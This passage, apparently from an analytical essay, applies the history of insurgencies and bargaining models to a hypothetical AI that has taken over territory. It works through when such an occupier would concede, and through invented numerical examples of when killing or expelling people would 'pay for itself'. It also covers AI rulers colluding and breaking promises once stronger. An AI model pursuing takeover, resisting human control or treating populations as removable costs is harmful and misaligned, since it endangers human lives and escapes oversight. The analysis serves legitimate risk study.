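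Suppose that autocracies lose 40 per cent of their wars and d is zero. Several values of a and g would fit these figures equally well. If a is 40 per cent and g is zero, an AI occupier would also lose 40 per cent of the time. If a is 5 and g is 35, removing the audience would nearly eliminate defeat. If a is 60 and g is −20, audiences help occupiers to win, perhaps by keeping them out of hopeless wars. A larger dataset of human wars would not help to choose between these, just as studies of democracies alone could not show how autocracies fare.

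Mack warned more broadly that a history of one war cannot separate what was peculiar to it from what will happen again. He compared generals who rely on historical precedents to the builders of the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* goes further and suggests that human ideas of what war is may not apply to nonhuman fighters.

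The historical evidence is still useful because some of the mechanisms behind past defeats do not depend on human psychology. Any occupier has to find people who hide, and any occupier that wants a population to work needs some of those people to comply. Findings about these problems are more likely to apply to an AI occupier than findings about polls, elections or morale.

### Settlers as a precedent

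Among historical rulers, settler regimes are most like an AI occupier whose hardware is all in the contested territory. Such an AI would be fighting for its survival, as Mack thought settlers would be.

An AI occupier could manufacture more fighters and copy the software that runs them, so it would not face the shortage of soldiers that wore down Rhodesia. It also would not have to worry about emigration or voters. It could still run short of chips, fuel or electricity.

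The comparison with South Africa holds only while an AI occupier needs human labour. People who mined its metals, repaired its power lines and built its machines could refuse to work, as South Africa's miners did. They would lose that leverage if robots took over these jobs.

Such an occupier would have more in common with the settlers of Australia and North America, who outnumbered the indigenous peoples and could do without their labour. Humans would far outnumber Karnofsky's 300 million copies, but he expects the copies to be able to pay for more. The precedent is imperfect because disease killed a large share of the indigenous population and the settlers took generations to arrive. But it shows that a ruler with no other home can hold territory permanently once it no longer needs the people it conquered.

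## What could still force an AI occupier to concede

### Resources with other uses

A ruler without voters still has to supply its forces. Chips that track insurgents and machines that guard power lines can't be used for the ruler's other projects. Mack lists economic, human and political resources among the things a small war uses up, and a government can run short of the first two whether or not it holds elections.

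In the model of staying or leaving, the yearly cost, c, should therefore include what the occupier could have gained by using the same resources elsewhere. In the earlier example, an occupier with no political costs lost 4 a year and stayed if it saw a 4 per cent chance that the insurgents would collapse. If its energy and machines would have earned 20 a year in another use, c is 20 and the occupier needs a 20 per cent chance, as the human government did. An AI system whose industry was growing quickly would give up the most by fighting a long war.

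The limits on mobilisation in Mack's cases were political, and human occupiers gave up long before they ran out of resources. Insurgents facing a ruler without such limits would probably have to do far more damage than the Vietminh or the FLN did.

Whether an AI occupier concedes also depends on its patience. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an impatient AI, for which a month's delay is a serious loss, would care less about taking over and be more willing to make a deal with people. A patient AI might plan so far ahead that a war of several years hardly matters to it. Material losses are more likely to make an AI concede early on, while machines are scarce and it is in a hurry.

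### Work that machines cannot yet do

AI systems run on chips, and in 2026 people still mine the materials for those chips, maintain the factories that make them, and build and repair the power stations that supply them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. No such population exists yet, but Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that one will by early 2036.

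*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who expects AI to need humans for about another 50 years. Lee argues that robots' hands are much cruder than human ones and that robots break down too often to replace people cheaply. Factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, Lee suggests, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to automate this work because they cannot make enough chips, and that more capable AI could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

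How many people an AI occupier still needs matters more than when it will stop needing any. Cotra thinks it might need only a few thousand, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there to do the jobs its robots can't. An occupier could guard and reward a few thousand workers and ignore everyone else, but it would find tens of millions, scattered across the world, much harder to control.

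Even a large workforce has little leverage if its members compete with each other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows this with a bargaining model. If an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until each receives only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A strike by one country's technicians would fail if another country's technicians took over the work. A ruler that controlled the food supply could also make refusal very hard to sustain.

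Cotra and Lee both think an AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces before robots could replace them. Cotra also accepts that AI systems might keep firm control of the world while depending on people for physical tasks. An AI could therefore rule for a time over people who were able to stop it from functioning. A strike then would seriously threaten the AI, but it would also give the AI another reason to automate.

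### Finding people who hide

Lyall and Wilson's finding that mechanised armies lose more often suggests that an army made only of machines would do badly. Its robots would not need to buy food, hire guides or ask for lodging, so they would have even less contact with residents than soldiers on a fortified base. The American brigade in Ramadi improved its position partly by putting soldiers on foot among the population. Robots could patrol among residents too, but people may be less willing to confide in them.

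Surveillance could make up for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in a territory of 10 million help the insurgents. The AI's monitoring correctly identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of everyone else, so it punishes 90,000 helpers and 99,000 others. Most of those punished are innocent, but helping the insurgents still raises a person's chance of punishment by 89 percentage points. By Kalyvas's reasoning, that gap should deter people very effectively.

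The insurgents would adapt by leaving their phones at home, sending messages by courier and destroying cameras. If these precautions leave the AI able to identify only 5 per cent of helpers, the gap falls to 4 points. The AI then punishes about 20 innocent people for every helper, which gives many families a reason for revenge.

China's rule in Xinjiang is some evidence that surveillance can help prevent attacks. Police there combined cameras, phone checks and a database that flagged suspects, and the region has had no large reported attack since 2017. But the government also held hundreds of thousands of people in camps and sent officials to stay in Uyghur families' homes, so the case cannot show what the technology would have achieved alone. The home visits suggest that even with very intrusive technology, the government still wanted people to watch and talk to residents.

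### Divisions among AI systems

If several AI systems ruled together, insurgents might turn them against each other. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky responds to a related objection, that no single system could dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. He argues that a balance of power among AI systems would not protect people if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems relative to that of humans. This is right if the systems cooperate, but he assumes that cooperation, which the objection gives reason to doubt.

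AI systems might find it easier than people to keep agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives, which would let others trust it with secrets. The same ability would make threats more believable, and the report warns of extortion and brinkmanship. A group of AI rulers could therefore be more stable than a human junta, or could trap itself in a conflict that no member could call off. The 2026 experiments on how consistently models choose do not settle this, because they did not test whether systems could govern together for years.

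Division among AI systems could also make things worse for the people under occupation. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that compete for human partners offer them more, but never more than the partners' cooperation is worth. Competition also favours systems that keep resources for themselves. Suppose some systems leave 10 per cent of their resources to people and others leave nothing, and monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 15 per cent of their holdings. The selfish systems lose 7.5 per cent on average, less than the 10 per cent the others give away, so they grow faster and eventually displace the others.

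### Rival powers

If an AI ruled only one territory, other states would have a motive to support insurgents against it, and outside support was among the best predictors of insurgent success in Lyall and Wilson's data. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar fear among governments, that the United States might use powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage and then trample its adversaries. Governments confident that this would happen might start a preventive war, although uncertainty about American power and intentions makes them easier to reassure. States with the same fear of an AI occupier could arm its subjects, which would be less dangerous than attacking it directly.

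The occupier could also threaten those states or buy them off. Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. States that back a rebellion can lose patience, as Zambia and Mozambique did when they pressed the Rhodesian guerrillas to compromise. And if an AI ruled everywhere, insurgents would have no foreign refuge like the camps in Pakistan that sustained the Afghan resistance.

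### Why a bargain might fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing on a division without fighting. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses this idea to ask whether people and AI systems of roughly equal power would go to war. Let q be the AI's chance of winning, and d the share of the disputed resources that the war would destroy. Each side prefers peace if it gets at least what it could expect from fighting:

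AI's minimum share = q(1 − d)

people's minimum share = (1 − q)(1 − d)

If the AI's chance of winning (q) is 50 per cent and war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake (d), each side will settle for 40 per cent, and they can bargain over the remaining 20. But if the AI puts its own chance at 70 per cent while people put theirs at 60, the AI demands 56 per cent and people demand 48, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. A long occupation would reduce the problem, since years of fighting would teach each side how strong the other was.

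Shifting power is a harder obstacle to overcome. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent within a year. People who fight now can expect 40 per cent of the resources every year, but if they wait, the AI can later limit them to 8 per cent. Even if it gave them everything for the first year, by the end of the third year they would have received less in total than if they had fought at once. The AI could promise never to lower their share, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

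Some concessions themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch that people control, which would be hard to divide in a compromise. Under an occupation, disarmament and the control of power stations would also be concessions of this kind, because whichever side gave way would be weaker in the next dispute.

Goldstein also thinks that a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline, the line between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such boundaries focal points, because each side expects the other to recognise them without being told. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, so people would have nothing comparable to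 spare in return for their own safety. Its data centres might also be in human cities, so attacking them would kill residents.

In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. So holding back makes sense only if a side is at least 50 per cent sure the other will do the same. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, in which either peace or mutual attack can be stable, depending on what each side expects. If the AI stands to gain from confrontation, however, conflict is the only stable result.

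Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts. AI systems and people could then trade repeatedly, so both sides would lose future gains if they fought. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* also favours bringing AI systems into the legal system over trying to control them. These proposals are most convincing while people still have something to sell. As Mohseni points out, the gains from trade disappear once the AI no longer needs people, and the law then protects people only if its enforcers care about them or are forced to protect them.

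A commenter on the online version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compares a hostile AI to a hurricane and doubts that negotiation would be possible. The comparison fails for a system that understands offers and can change its plans, but it partly holds if the AI is far more powerful than humans. Goldstein excludes that case, noting that strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills.

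### When the occupier cannot leave

Most of the human occupiers who lost could go home, but an AI would have nowhere to go if all its hardware was in the disputed territory or if it ruled the whole world. In the model, V would be enormous because leaving would mean its destruction, so it would stay even if it saw almost no chance that the insurgents would collapse. It could still end the war by offering terms, dividing the territory, driving people out or killing them.

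Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This would also give an AI occupier somewhere to retreat to, which might make withdrawal possible again. But it would mean giving a potential enemy a secure base.

The ruler's choice depends on its need for human labour. In an invented example, controlling the population takes 4 units of resources a year, and killing or expelling everyone would take 30 units once.

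| | Ruler needs people's work | Ruler hardly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of their work | 10 | 1 |
| Yearly gain or loss from keeping them under control | +6 | −3 |
| Years before removing them pays for itself | Never | 10 |
| Yearly gain or loss if resistance raises the cost of control to 8 | +2 | −7 |
| Years before removing them then pays for itself | Never | About 4 |

In the first case, resistance takes away most of what the ruler gains from the people it governs, so the ruler has good reason to offer them better terms. In the second, the same resistance makes removing them break even sooner. Dividing the territory could prevent this, but only if the ruler does not want their land. If it could leave people alone behind a guarded border for 0.5 a year, removing them would break even only after 60 years.

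Human history offers some support for this reasoning. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) uses a model of conflict to predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resource revenue is high and labour productivity is low. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. A government that depends on oil revenue has less to lose by killing its subjects than one that depends on their work, although human killers also act from hatred and fear, which an AI might not share.

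An AI that depended little on people would not necessarily kill them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, so even slight concern for people might save many of them. A weaker AI might have more reason to kill, because it would find people harder to control by other means, though it might also spare some as allies. Redwood Research's figures, which Greenblatt presents as guesses, are that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover and that the chance of extinction is 25 per cent.

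John Clark Levin replies that people would resist if an AI's industry were destroying their habitat. He expects that they would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated as a threat, with few outcomes in between, and he puts the average death toll after a takeover at around 89 per cent. Levin gives too little weight to surrender and separation, which have ended many unequal wars. But he is right that resistance could give an AI that was indifferent to people a reason to kill them.

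Submitting might not save people either. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, says an AI might ignore people in remote places because they posed no threat. Its factories and power plants could still make the planet too hot for them, or cover the land they lived on.

### When survival stops being enough

Kissinger's line that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose has a less famous companion, quoted on the site WIST, that "The conventional army loses if it does not win." The claim about the guerrilla depends on the claim about the army. An occupier that cannot win is losing only if each year of war does it more harm than the territory does it good, and if it has a better alternative. France and the United States met both conditions.

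Guerrillas might not be able to force an AI occupier to concede just by surviving. If it gained more from the occupation each year than it lost, it would come out ahead however long they survived. If it had no other home, it might go on fighting even at a yearly loss. And if it no longer needed the population, it could remove the people who fed and hid the guerrillas.

Time normally favours guerrillas because the occupier's patience runs out. Against an AI that was still improving, it could work the other way. Mohseni's model gives an upper limit on what an AI that cares nothing for people would leave them in order to avoid a breakdown:

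people's share ≤ dependence + cost of conflict

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. The cost of conflict is the further fraction that people could destroy by fighting. Together they set the limit on what the AI would concede. In an invented example, people need 10 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If dependence is 40 per cent and people can destroy another 5, the limit is 45 per cent, and a tolerable settlement is possible. If automation later cuts dependence to 3 per cent and better defences cut the possible damage to 2, the limit falls to 5 per cent, and no settlement would give people what they need.

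These changes are assumptions in Mohseni's model. Automation could take several decades, as Lee expects, or people could find new ways to do damage as the AI grew. But if the limit fell, guerrillas who survived for twenty years would have a much weaker bargaining position than when they began. They would need to secure terms while the AI still depended on human workers, and the terms would have to include something it could not later take back, such as human control of its power supply.
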